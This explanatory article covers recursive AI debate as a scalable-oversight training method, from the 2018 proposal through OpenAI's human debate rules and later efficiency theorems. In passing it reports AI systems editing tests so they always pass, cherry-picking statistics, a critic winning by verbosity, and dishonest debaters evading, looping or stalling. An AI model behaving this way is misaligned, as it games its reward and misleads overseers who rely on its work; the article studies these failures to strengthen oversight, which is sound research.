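# Recursive debate between AI systems: narrowing a dispute to one claim and judging only that claim

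## What is AI debate, and what does it mean to recurse on one claim?

AI debate is a method for training AI systems. Two systems argue for opposing positions on a question, a judge decides which one won, and the verdict sets the reward each system learns from. The judge, a human or a weaker AI model standing in for one, could not have checked the whole argument alone. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In later recursive versions, the debaters split an argument into smaller claims, debate one they disagree about, and repeat until the judge has a single narrow claim to rule on.

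### Work that the supervisor cannot check

Developers shape much of a modern model's behaviour through reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, the answer gets a score (the reward), and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This works well when a program can score the answer, for instance by running tests on code or comparing a final number with the known solution. When a program can't, a person or a model that imitates a person's judgements has to score it.

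Irving and colleagues sorted tasks by how much a person can do. A person can label an image, so an AI system can copy the person. Most people can't show a robot how to do a backflip, but they can watch one and say whether it was good. For other tasks, a person can neither do the work nor tell whether it is right, because the answer is too hard to follow or contains a flaw too subtle to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may be just as hard to judge and may have flaws of its own, which would need further criticism. Debate is an attempt to make this regress of criticisms useful.

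Scalable oversight is the problem of giving accurate feedback to a system when the people giving it have limited skill and time. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, use the example of an AI agent doing a research project in the quantitative social sciences. The agent has to make many decisions that its instructions do not cover. It might calculate hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and then write up whichever one looks most surprising. The finished paper could look respectable, and even an expert would struggle to judge it directly. If the judge misses the trick and rewards the paper, training makes the trick more common. In coding environments with small configuration mistakes, AI systems have often learned to edit the tests so that they always pass.

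Software companies already have an everyday version of the problem. At Meta, according to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026), the number of significant lines in each code change landed by a human rose by 105.9 percent in a year. The number of changes per developer per month rose by 51 percent, and the share of changes that reviewers got to within 24 hours fell. Another AI could do the reviewing, but there is some reason to doubt that this is enough by itself. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found no correlation between using AI for review and having less trouble keeping up. This evidence is only correlational, and perhaps the most overloaded teams turn to AI reviewers first.

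Trust is a separate problem from volume. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that developers cannot assume a code-writing system is trustworthy, since it could introduce a vulnerability by accident or on purpose. If so, a reviewer needs a reason to look hard for flaws, and the judge needs a way to tell real flaws from invented ones.

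### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei's answer was to make the two systems compete. The simplest version of their game has five parts:

1. Both systems see the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, so each system tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

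The judge also needs instructions, and the paper suggests they could be as simple as awarding the win to whichever agent said the most useful true thing.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a judge asking where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge would probably side with Bob at this point. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind, and resigns.

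The debate follows one line of argument, so the judge never gets a list of everything relevant to Alaska and Bali. A debater who leaves that line loses. If Alice had answered the Bali suggestion by switching to Hawaii, she would have conceded that Bali beats Alaska. The game is meant to reward a system for giving the best answer at the start, and it could not do that if debaters could change their answers later. This feels unnatural because in human conversation, changing one's mind is often a good sign.

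The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honest answers win more often, and a system that trains by playing against itself, as the strongest Go programs did, should drift towards giving them. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as an empirical question. They supported it with a theorem about idealised judges and a small experiment on images of handwritten digits, but neither settles how people would judge arguments in ordinary language.

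In the original game, both debaters choose what to argue for, so neither is forced to lie. To test debate, researchers often assign the sides instead. The honest debater defends the correct answer truthfully, and the dishonest debater defends a worse answer by any means the rules allow. If the honest debater keeps winning against the best lies available, a system that is free to choose its side should learn to argue honestly.

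### The verdict is a reward

AI debate is mainly meant for training, after which the system can answer questions without debating. Two chatbots could also debate in front of a user who wants advice. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, distinguish debate before a judge from a family of methods, also called debate, in which several models discuss a problem and take a majority vote. Those methods are meant to improve the immediate answer and have no judge who assigns rewards.

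In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, for example, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment at Google DeepMind that trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems. One copy of the model, Alice, writes a solution, and another copy, Bob, writes a critique. A smaller model, which stays fixed during training, reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The training algorithm uses both rewards to adjust the one model that plays both parts. The researchers used the correct answers to the problems only to measure how training was going, not to set the rewards.

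Humans can also be the judges in this scheme, but they could not read every debate. Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict what a human judge would decide and using it to judge most debates. They say the predictor can be weaker than the debaters, as long as judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

Because the verdict serves as the system's reward, a judge who rejects a correct answer withholds a reward the system deserved. Accepting a wrong answer rewards flawed reasoning and teaches the system to use it. Elasky and colleagues consider this the more serious error.

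The debaters also learn to do whatever wins, which may not be telling the truth. In early runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues found that Bob's critiques grew much longer and that Bob soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long text. Once they capped critiques at 150 words, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones held roughly steady for much longer than when Alice trained without a critic.

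### One path through a tree of claims

Recursive debate changes what the judge has to decide. It starts from the premise that any large claim rests on smaller ones. In an example from Li and colleagues, Alice claims that a certain statistical assumption is justified, and she cites the published papers in the field as support. Each paper gives her a sub-claim, which is that the paper is correct and supports the assumption. Splitting up a claim in this way is called decomposition. It needs a rule for judging the large claim from its sub-claims, which in this example is majority vote. Other decompositions may use a stricter rule, where the large claim stands only if every sub-claim is true.

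Each sub-claim rests on further sub-claims, forming a claim tree with the original question at the top and claims simple enough to check at the bottom. These trees get large quickly. If every claim splits into q parts over d rounds, there are q^d claims at the bottom, so five parts and four rounds give 625.

In a recursive debate, the debaters choose one disputed sub-claim and recurse on it, which means it becomes the subject of a new round with its own decomposition and dispute. The depth, d, is the number of such rounds between the original question and the end. The claims that the debaters pass through form a path, and the judge directly decides only the final claim on it. In the example with 625 claims at the bottom, the judge would rule on one. Whoever wins the final claim wins the whole debate.

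Judging one claim out of 625 can provide evidence about the rest if strong opponents chose the path to that claim. A path drawn at random would usually miss a lone false claim. Irving and colleagues compared the situation to Go. The best opening move depends on a tree of possible games too large for any spectator to examine. Yet an amateur can watch two professionals play a single game, count the score at the end, and get decent evidence about which of them is stronger, because both players were trying to win.

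In a free debate, by contrast, the judge weighs everything that the debaters said. In the free debates that Kenton and colleagues ran, the judge reads the full solution and the full critique and then votes. The 2018 game is somewhere in between, since the judge sees the whole transcript but the transcript is supposed to follow one line of argument. Free debate is simpler to set up and gives the judge all the context, but the judge then has to keep track of it. A team at OpenAI tried free-text debates between people in 2019, and *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, reports that the dishonest debater could often ignore an awkward question or pretend not to understand it. Judges struggled to remember which objections were still unanswered, and the debates stayed unreliable even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The team turned to recursion partly to stop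 this kind of evasion.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) write in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that debate proposals are typically recursive for efficiency. The debaters follow a single branch, and the human judges only the last sub-problem on it.

### A pull request that comes down to a version number

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) explains recursive debate with an example from software. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program, which somebody normally reviews before it becomes part of the code. Suppose a company wants to train an AI system to write large, complicated pull requests but does not want an expert to read each one in full. Alice writes the pull request, and Bob reviews it.

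Bob first claims that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. Alice traces through the function on that input, step by step, and argues that it returns the right value. Bob disputes only one step of the trace, a call to a library (code that someone else wrote and that Alice's program relies on). He claims the library does not do what Alice says it does. Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob answers that the production environment, where the program runs, has a different version of the library from the one in the documentation.

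The judge can look that up. The table shows how the judge's job shrinks along the way.

| Depth | Claim in dispute | What it would take to check it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The pull request is correct | Reading and understanding the whole change |
| 1 | One function returns the right value on one input | Following that function through every step |
| 2 | One library call behaves as Alice says | Knowing the library |
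| 3 | The documentation matches the version in production | Looking up a version number |

The judge decides the debate about the entire pull request after reading almost none of the code. If the versions differ, Bob wins, and training makes Alice less likely to write similar code. If they match, Alice wins and receives the reward.

This thought experiment makes two steps look easier than they are. A win for Alice shows only that one objection failed. It supports the rest of the pull request because Bob wanted to win and could have attacked anything, so Bob presumably had no better objection. That inference depends on how good Bob is at finding bugs. A win for Bob may not show that the code is wrong, even if Bob is right about the library version. The library may have changed between versions without any change to the call that Alice relies on, and the judge cannot tell from the version number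 alone whether the rest of the argument holds. A careful Alice would point this out, and the debate would need another round to deal with it.

Still, the example shows why people find the idea attractive. They hope that a liar must make a false claim somewhere, and that the opponent can lead the judge to it. The following sections examine whether this is true, starting with the rules that are supposed to help the opponent do this.

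## How do the rules narrow a dispute to one claim?

The OpenAI team began with debates that had no recursion. In the second half of 2019, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving wanted to find out whether debate could help a judge get correct answers from experts who knew much more. People who understood the questions debated in place of capable AI systems. Barnes and colleagues compare the problem to hiring a physicist and paying by how good the answers look to a layperson. The physicist has a reason to be lazy and wrong, and so would an AI system rewarded the same way. If the team could find rules under which human experts had to be honest to win, similar rules might work for training AI.

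The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted puzzles that the debaters really understood. A question about a slinky caused trouble because videos clearly show what the toy does, but nobody on the project could easily find a convincing explanation for it.

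### Free debate was too easy to dodge

At first the debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. It would then compare the workers' accuracy with two baselines, their accuracy with no help and their accuracy after reading a single explanation, which could be for the right answer or the wrong one. But the team worried that the workers were hurrying, and brought in better judges who could talk to the debaters. These judges spent about an hour on a debate and still could not decide reliably.

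In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest debater avoided answering by asking what "varying" meant and adding a question of their own. The honest debater then had two questions to respond to, and the original one was still unanswered. In many debates, both sides ended up repeating the most persuasive part of their case in slightly different words.

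It also mattered which debater chose how to break down the problem. A dishonest debater could break it down in the wrong way and then fill in the pieces with true statements. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they spent the debate attacking this framework than when they built their own argument and made the other side attack it. The team also worried that speaking first or last could give a debater an advantage. They decided that both debaters should move at the same time, and that each should have to build an argument and get a chance to attack the other's.

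In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Barnes argued that better reading comprehension in the judge would not be enough to fix the problem. If two physicists discuss a problem in front of someone who knows no physics, and each says the other has made a mistake, the listener can't tell whose mistake to look into, however carefully they listen. The team hoped the debaters would know, so the rules had to draw on that knowledge while stopping the dishonest debater from changing the subject.

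The team aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. A small statistical edge over the baselines would not have been enough, because in theory the honest side has a systematic advantage in debate, and the team wanted to see that advantage in practice.

### The rules of early 2020

The rules that Barnes and colleagues published in 2020 work like this:

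1. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. Both write an argument at the same time, made of two to four supporting claims. The argument, including the claim or objection it supports, has to fit in 250 characters, or about forty words.
2. Each debater reads the other's argument and writes objections to it, again at the same time. They can raise as many as fit in another 250 characters. An objection can attack one supporting claim or the way the claims fit together.
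3. Each debater goes through the objections to their own argument and either concedes or challenges each one. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument. To challenge an objection is to stake the debate on its being wrong.
4. If there are challenged objections, one of them becomes the subject of a new round. One debater defends the original claim, the other defends the objection, and the number of rounds left goes down by one.
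5. When no rounds are left, or no challenged objections remain, the judge decides. The team called this arbitration.

The judge decides whether the claim together with the objection is more accurate and helpful than the claim alone. They see the transcript of every round, since they may need the earlier ones to understand what the words in the last one refer to. But they judge only the last round, and whoever wins it wins the debate. A debater can also cross-examine the opponent by questioning a copy of it saved earlier in the debate, and can quote the answers in an argument.

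Under these rules, the dishonest debater can't ignore an objection, because they have to concede it or challenge it. They also can't distract from it with a new question, because the next round is about a specific claim and a specific objection to it. The judge no longer has to remember which points are still unanswered.

The option to concede keeps honest debaters from losing over quibbles. A forty-word argument leaves a lot out, so even a truthful one will contain slightly imprecise statements. If the honest debater couldn't accept a correction and move on, the dishonest debater could win the whole debate by correctly pointing out a small inaccuracy.

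However, a dishonest debater can also exploit concessions. They could concede the objection that ruins their case and challenge a weaker one. The debate then moves on to the weaker objection, and the new round decides everything. The honest debater can guard against this by raising only objections they could win, so that it doesn't matter which one the opponent challenges. That takes some discipline, since people in ordinary arguments tend to include their weaker points too.

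The forum user abramdemski (2020), in *How should AI debate be judged?*, raised a different worry about the depth limit. Debaters who know when a debate will end can say something indefensible in the last round, when nobody can challenge it. One round earlier, they can say something that would take more than one round to refute, and so on back to the start. abramdemski suggested ending debates at random, so that every statement faces the same expected amount of scrutiny. Christiano replied that if a debater says X follows from Y and Z, and no rounds are left, the judge should accept it only if Y, Z and the step to X are all self-evident. Otherwise "I don't know but I suspect X" is a better answer than "definitely X". This answers the objection in principle, but only if judges notice when something that sounds obvious isn't.

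### Counting primes

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with the question of how many prime numbers there are up to 20, which anyone can check. The correct answer is eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19). The dishonest debater claims there are nine, and the honest debater objects that there are eight.

In this example, the judge can't count primes that far. The dishonest debater has to support the number nine with smaller claims, and the natural way is to split the range at 10. Each half contains four primes, so the dishonest debater must claim either that one half contains five or that four and four add up to nine. Either claim is false, and the honest debater can object to it. Here the dishonest debater claims there are five primes up to 10. The honest debater objects that there are four, and the next round is about that disagreement.

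The dishonest debater now has to defend the claim that there are five primes up to 10, and splits the range again. There really are three primes up to 5, so the extra one has to be in the other part. The new claim is that there are two primes between 5 and 10.

This claim is ambiguous, because "between" could include 5. If it does, the claim is true, since 5 and 7 are both prime, but the argument as a whole counts 5 twice, and the honest debater would object to how the claims fit together. So the honest debater first asks an earlier copy of the opponent what "between" means. The copy answers that the range starts after 5, and the honest debater objects that the range contains only one prime. Neither debater has anything further to dispute, so the judge checks 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, sees that only 7 is prime, and gives the honest debater the win for the entire debate.

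| Round | Dishonest debater's claim | Honest debater's objection | Numbers to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 9 primes up to 20 | There are 8 | 20 |
| 2 | There are 5 primes up to 10 | There are 4 | 10 |
| 3 | There are 2 primes between 5 and 10 | There is 1 | 5 |

The two counts differ by exactly one in every round, so the error gets easier to see as the range shrinks. Even for the number of primes up to a million, about twenty rounds of halving would leave a single number, and the judge would only have to decide whether that number is prime.

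It works because the honest debater can count the primes and so knows which half contains the extra one. If they had objected to the other half, they would have been attacking a true claim and would have lost the debate, despite having the right answer to the original question.

### Who gets to choose?

A round can end with several objections in dispute, and someone has to choose which one to pursue. The judge is poorly placed to choose because, as Barnes told Filan, they would be guessing every time, unable to tell which claim is false until they had seen where the argument leads.

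The opponent is a more natural choice because they have a reason to look for the flaw, as Bob does when he reviews Alice's pull request. But under the OpenAI rules, both debaters build arguments and raise objections, so each is the other's opponent. This leaves two trees of arguments to search, and the debate can follow only one path.

The 2020 rules leave the choice undefined. In its tests, the team let the dishonest debater choose, to be conservative. Any later rule would presumably favor the honest debater more, so if the honest debater still won, the team wouldn't have to worry much about the exact rule.

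The dishonest debater can avoid the objection they fear most, but only by choosing another that is actually in dispute. If the honest debater has been careful, they are on the right side of all of them. In the primes example, the dishonest debater could have steered towards the honest debater's argument instead and attacked the claim that there are four primes up to 10, but they would still have been defending the same false number. The choice does let them pick the most confusing dispute, which can help them because some true claims are much harder to defend in forty words than others.

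This rule can only work in a test, where the experimenters have assigned the sides, because in training nobody knows in advance which debater is dishonest.

In August 2020 Barnes advertised for people to play the dishonest side against OpenAI's trained honest debaters. The notice asked for people with good physics ability who were "very good at argumentation and deception" and who believed that a dishonest strategy should win. The judges would have five minutes to judge only the final round. Suitable judges had also been hard to find. *Debate update*, published by Barnes and Christiano that December, describes a screening test for online workers. To pass, a worker had to get all five critical reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics problem wrong. The team wanted people who would pay attention but couldn't solve the puzzles on their own.

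### Better answers instead of true claims

By then the rules had changed in several ways. The first version asked whether a claim was better with or without an objection, which in practice often meant asking whether the claim was true. This is sometimes a bad question, and Barnes and Christiano give the philosophers' example "The King of France is bald". France has no king, so it is unclear whether the sentence is false or neither true nor false. Barnes gave Filan the more ordinary example of someone sitting in a chair, who is still in one sense but moving through space very fast in another.

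In the later version, the debaters dispute the answer to a question. Each debater supports their answer with several sub-questions and answers to them, and can offer a different answer to any of the opponent's sub-questions. The judge then compares two answers to the same question. The prime-counting example already fits this format, because "five" and "four" are rival answers to "how many primes are there up to 10?"

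The change also makes it easier for debaters to be honest about uncertainty. A judge would find it awkward to rule a statement like "this is probably the case" true or false, but as an answer it can beat a confident one if the debater can show that the confidence is unjustified. The team also added a question to each round about whether the answers together support the conclusion, and a way to score answers that come with probabilities.

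The drawback is that "better" depends on what the answer is for. Barnes gave an example from American policy debate, a competitive format for students. One team reportedly argued that the judges should favour its answer because this would make policy debate more fun, which would be good for students. Barnes didn't think that rules could fully prevent this kind of appeal, or that they should, because many important questions are about what somebody ought to do. But such appeals still let a dishonest debater argue about something other than the facts.

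### Loops, and paying to avoid them

To use debate in real training, the team also needed a way to choose the next branch without knowing which debater was honest. One option was to have both debaters propose a branch, then pick one proposal at random. This treats the debaters equally, and the honest one's choice is followed about half of the time.

Barnes and Christiano found a problem with it that they call looping. Whenever the dishonest debater's proposal comes up, that debater can return the debate to the same question by asking it again. The honest debater then loses any progress made towards a claim the judge can check.

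Suppose the honest debater needs to make four choices in a row to reach a checkable claim, and every choice by the dishonest debater sends the debate back to the start. If each debater is equally likely to make each choice, this takes 30 rounds on average. If the honest debater needs ten in a row, it takes 2,046. A depth limit would stop the debate before then, but it would leave the judge with a claim they can't evaluate.

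This matters even if the dishonest debater never wins. Barnes said the team was just as worried about forced draws, because a method whose debates always end in a draw is useless for training. A debater who is going to lose would prefer to spend the rest of the debate on an irrelevant question that nobody can settle.

The solution was to deduct a small part of a debater's score in exchange for choosing the next branch. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to make that trade. If only one is willing, that debater chooses. If both are, one of them is picked at random to choose, and if neither is, the debate ends.

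An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can pay several times to reach it and earn the money back by winning. A dishonest debater facing a sound argument has no mistake to find, so they lose the debate and whatever they paid. The payments are meant to make debaters reveal whether they expect that a branch contains a mistake.

The size of the deduction for each choice matters. Suppose a win is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and each choice reduces the debater's score by 0.05. An honest debater who wins after four choices ends up with 0.8. But a dishonest debater who can force a draw by making ten choices ends up with −0.5, which is better than losing. If the deduction is 0.15, stalling for ten choices leaves them with −1.5, so they would rather lose. The honest debater still ends up with 0.4 after winning in four choices, but would end up with −0.5 after winning in ten. So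 in this example, a deduction large enough to prevent stalling also makes it unprofitable to pursue mistakes that are very deep in the argument.

The team tried another way to penalise bad claims. Christiano explained in the discussion started by abramdemski that under the 2020 rules, if a debate about X leads to a disagreement about Y, the debate moves entirely to Y and the judge ignores the dispute about X. By July 2020 the team was working with rules under which the debaters return to X after settling Y. They can then make new arguments, and one of them may realise that they should concede. Christiano thought it was important to eventually penalise a debater for saying something untenable about X, on top of whatever they gained or lost in the debate about Y.

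It is hard to say how well this worked. Barnes told Filan that the team believed changes to the rules had stopped debates from focusing on the wrong thing. The team based this on practice debates, many of them internal, and Barnes thought "experiments" was a slightly strong word for them. The arguments for payments also mostly assume rational players, and a model early in training may not be very rational.

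### What each method gives a dishonest player

The methods differ mainly in what they ask of the honest debater and in how much room they leave for stalling.

| Who chooses the next claim | What honesty needs in order to win | What a dishonest player can try |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | Lucky guesses | Hide one false claim among many true ones |
| The opponent | An opponent who knows where the mistake is | Make mistakes that are hard to locate, or attack true claims that are hard to explain |
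| One of the debaters, at random | Enough turns at choosing | Keep going back to the same question |
| A debater who pays | A path to the mistake that is short enough to afford | Stall, if a draw is worth more than the payments |
| The dishonest debater (tests only) | No claims or objections that the honest debater can't defend | Pick the most confusing dispute |

Payments look like the best of these for training, because they don't require anyone to know who is honest, and they penalize wasting time. But like leaving the choice to the opponent, they assume that an honest debater can tell where the other argument goes wrong. A debater who knows only that it goes wrong somewhere would be paying to guess. Later protocols try to make such guesses more useful. For example, Li and colleagues propose having the opponent draw a sub-claim at random with carefully chosen weights.

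The debates that Anthropic (2023) described do not involve choosing a branch. Two debaters and a judge share one continuous conversation with no explicit tree, and the judge evaluates the entire argument instead of a single crux. The judge is trained alongside the debaters, and together they work out the norms of debate. Anthropic expected this to be less brittle than a formal structure, but also that some questions would take enormous effort to resolve and others might be impossible.

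## Why should the final round be about a narrow claim?

Judges can check small facts in fields they know little about. Someone who has never studied physics can look up a version number or check whether 7 is prime, but they can't reliably choose between two long arguments about floating ice, because both will contain steps they can't follow. They may choose the side that sounds more confident or writes more, as the judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment did when critiques had no word limit.

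Debaters can usually split a long argument into smaller parts. Irving and colleagues observed in 2018 that most long arguments are long because they cover many separate points, and a judge who needs only one of them can skip the rest. Some arguments seem harder to shorten because every step depends on the one before. Even then, a debater can state the conclusion of the first half, and the debate can move to whichever half is in dispute.

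If the conclusion is false, at least one of the smaller claims it is broken into must be false too, and the opponent has a reason to point the judge to that claim. So the dispute should narrow until it concerns a single claim small enough for the judge to evaluate.

The judge shouldn't decide when the dispute is narrow enough, though. In the vacation debate, a judge who felt sure about Bali, and then about Alaska, would both times have lacked a fact that came up in the next turn. This is why the 2018 game ends when a debater resigns, however confident the judge feels.

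### Four conditions for trusting the verdict

A verdict on a small claim is useful only if it also settles the large claim that the debate started from. Four conditions have to hold:

1. The sub-claims really decide their parent, the larger claim they support. If all of them are true, the parent is true, and if one of them is false, the parent fails.
2. Whenever the parent is false, the path reaches a false sub-claim.
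3. The claim keeps its meaning along the path.
4. The judge decides the final claim correctly.

Suppose Alice's original answer is false. By condition 1, at least one of her sub-claims is false, and by condition 2, the debaters pick a false one to debate. By condition 3, that same claim is the one they debate in the next round. This repeats each round until they reach a false final claim, which the judge rejects by condition 4. If Alice's answer is true and she supports it honestly, all her sub-claims are true, so Bob has no false claim to find wherever he leads the debate.

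Some claims don't fit condition 1 because they can be true even if a few of their sub-claims are false. For example, Alice may base a claim on the majority of papers in a field. Bob could then win unfairly by leading the judge to a single bad paper, so debates about such claims need extra rules.

Conditions 1 to 3 have to hold in every round, so small failure rates add up. If each round has an independent 1 percent chance of losing track of the error, the chance of keeping track of it through 20 rounds is about 82 percent. At 5 percent per round, it is about 36 percent. Each extra round makes the judge's job easier but adds another chance of losing the error, so adding rounds does not always improve the debate.

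### A million steps and twenty halvings

All four conditions can hold at once if the dispute is about a computation. Suppose Alice claims that a program gives a certain result after 2^20 (about a million) steps, and Bob disagrees. Alice writes down the state she says the program had halfway through, meaning everything in its memory and its place in the instructions. Bob says whether she went wrong before or after that point, and they repeat this with the half he picks. After 20 halvings, one step is left, and the judge carries it out.

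An eight-step program shows why Alice can't avoid being caught. It starts with 1 and doubles it at each step, so the correct result is 256, but Alice claims it is 320.

| Steps in dispute | Alice's claim | Her state for the middle | Where the error is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 becomes 320 | 20 | First half |
| 4 | 1 becomes 20 | 5 | First half |
| 2 | 1 becomes 5 | 2 | Second half |
| 1 | 2 becomes 5 | None | The judge doubles 2 and gets 4 |

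Alice could have told the truth about the first midpoint, which is 16. She would then have to defend the claim that 16 becomes 320 after four more doublings, when it becomes 256. Whichever midpoint she gives, at least one half of the calculation must contain an error.

Condition 1 holds because a run of the program is correct if both halves are correct. Condition 2 holds because Bob can run the program himself and compare his numbers with Alice's. The number 20 means the same thing in every round, which satisfies condition 3, and anyone who can double 2 satisfies condition 4. The verdict shows that Alice is wrong, but the judge never finds out that the answer is 256, and Bob could have won while believing that it was 300.

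Irving and colleagues pointed out that halving works only for deterministic programs, which always do the same thing given the same input. If a program makes random choices, Alice and Bob could both run it honestly and get different states in the middle.

### What debaters with unlimited computing power could settle

In principle, a judge could use halving on computations too long for anyone to run. A program with 2^100 steps needs only 100 halvings to reach a single step. This kind of efficiency is the reason for the best-known theorem about debate, which concerns a class of problems called PSPACE.

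PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The time can grow exponentially. One example is working out who wins a game of Go under perfect play, if the game has a turn limit. Another is simulating a physical system for an exponential number of steps, as long as the description of the system stays small.

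Irving and colleagues built up to PSPACE from a judge who works alone. With limited time, this judge can solve only fairly easy problems. If one AI system proposes a solution, the judge can also handle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as a large jigsaw puzzle. If a second system can reply, the judge can decide whether any proposal survives every objection. With more turns, the question becomes whether Alice has a move such that, for every reply from Bob, she has another move, and so on until a quick check settles it. Any problem in PSPACE can take this form. They therefore proved that for every such problem there is a judge with limited time for whom debate gives the right answer, if both debaters play perfectly and the number of turns can grow with the length of the question.

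Perfect play is a demanding assumption. Alice would have to know the midpoint of a computation with 2^100 steps, which would take about 40 trillion years to run at a billion steps per second. Irving and colleagues gave the debaters unlimited computing power in the proof, and they called the result an analogy because they did not expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. Still, the theorem shows that a judge's limited time doesn't by itself restrict debate to easy problems.

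### Making the debaters write everything out

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) looked for protocols that an honest debater with limited computing power could win. They call a debate doubly efficient if the honest debater does little more work than it takes to solve the problem, and the judge does much less. They also wanted the protocols to cover tasks that depend on human judgement, such as deciding whether a passage in a contract is acceptable. They treat human judgement as an oracle, which answers yes-or-no questions without showing how it gets the answers.

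Their simplest protocol takes three moves:

1. Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, including what she thinks a human would say wherever the reasoning calls for a judgement.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier parts it relies on, and asks a human at most one question.

Here Bob skips the halving and goes straight to the final claim. This relies on a form of cross-examination, which makes debate more powerful. If the reasoning takes T steps, the number of operations each debater needs grows roughly as T log T, and the number of human judgements stays the same however large T gets. The honest debater wins even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power, so for tasks of this kind it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

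People don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the protocol to uncertain judgements. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, and asks an AI system to review the literature and leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice excludes a study and predicts that 75 percent of people would say it has such a flaw. If Bob disputes the prediction, human raters look at that one study. Alice wins if the share who say the study has such a flaw is close enough to 75 percent.

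This works only if small errors in Alice's predictions don't add up to a large error in her conclusion. The theorem measures this risk with a number K. If every predicted probability is off by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer can be off by at most K points. The judge needs a number of human judgements proportional to K², so if K is as large as the square root of T, the debate takes about as much human judgement as checking every step.

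A constant number of human judgements can also be large. Even when K is 1, as it would be for a task of asking a single question and returning the answer, the published protocol needs about 20 million human judgements for one disputed step. A practical version could use far fewer by accepting more error, but the theorem guarantees only that the number won't grow with the length of the argument.

### Why have an opponent at all?

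Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate needs two equally able AI systems, one of which tells the truth, and that this may be unrealistic. The 2023 protocol doesn't need equal ability, because the honest debater can beat a much stronger opponent. But the honest debater still has to be able to follow the whole argument, and something still has to make one of the two systems honest.

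Computer scientists have long known ways for a weak computer to check the work of a single powerful one that it doesn't trust. These interactive proofs need an exact mathematical description of the task, so they generally fail when some of the steps are human judgements. Chen and colleagues found methods that work with a single AI system if the task is robust, meaning the answer stays the same even if a small fraction of the judgements are wrong. The judge can then spot-check the judgements. If it takes errors in 1 percent of them to change the answer, on the order of a hundred checks can be enough.

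The 2023 paper suggests that many tasks could be made robust, for instance by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. But some tasks are fragile, meaning one mistake can change the result. The paper mentions misplaced commas in laws and contracts that cost governments and companies millions of dollars. If one step in a million is wrong and the answer depends on it, a hundred random checks will find it about 0.01 percent of the time, so the judge needs somebody who knows where to look. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method with a single AI system can work for every task that relies on an oracle.

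But Bob can only point to a mistake in something Alice has written down, and the full argument may be too long to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a blog post about the 2023 paper, describes a model that has learned good shortcuts from enormous amounts of training data. To write out its reasoning in a form people could check, the model might have to go back through much of that data.

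Recursion could help because the debaters would expand only the steps they dispute. Suppose the model's argument has 1,000 steps, and explaining each one to a person takes 1,000 smaller steps. Writing everything out would take a million steps, while writing the short version and expanding one disputed step would take only 2,000. But Bob has to choose which step to expand before seeing the explanation, and he may not know which one is wrong.

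### How much does the judge have to read?

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out the fewest bits a judge has to look at to decide a debate correctly. A bit is a single 0 or 1, from either the question or the debaters' writing.

The computation is written as a circuit of gates, each of which takes two bits and outputs one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. If her answer is wrong, at least one output doesn't follow from its inputs, and Bob gives the number of that gate. The judge looks up the gate's two inputs and its output and checks them. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads log₂(s) bits for the gate's number and 3 bits for its inputs and output. With 2^20 gates, the total is 23 bits.

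It would be hard for the judge to read many fewer bits and still decide reliably. A judge who reads k bits, and uses each one to decide where to look next, can reach at most 2^k places. If the answer could depend on any one of a million bits in the question, the judge has to be able to reach all of them, which takes reading about 20 bits. A judge who chooses at random where to look, and can be wrong up to a third of the time, could read at most three fewer.

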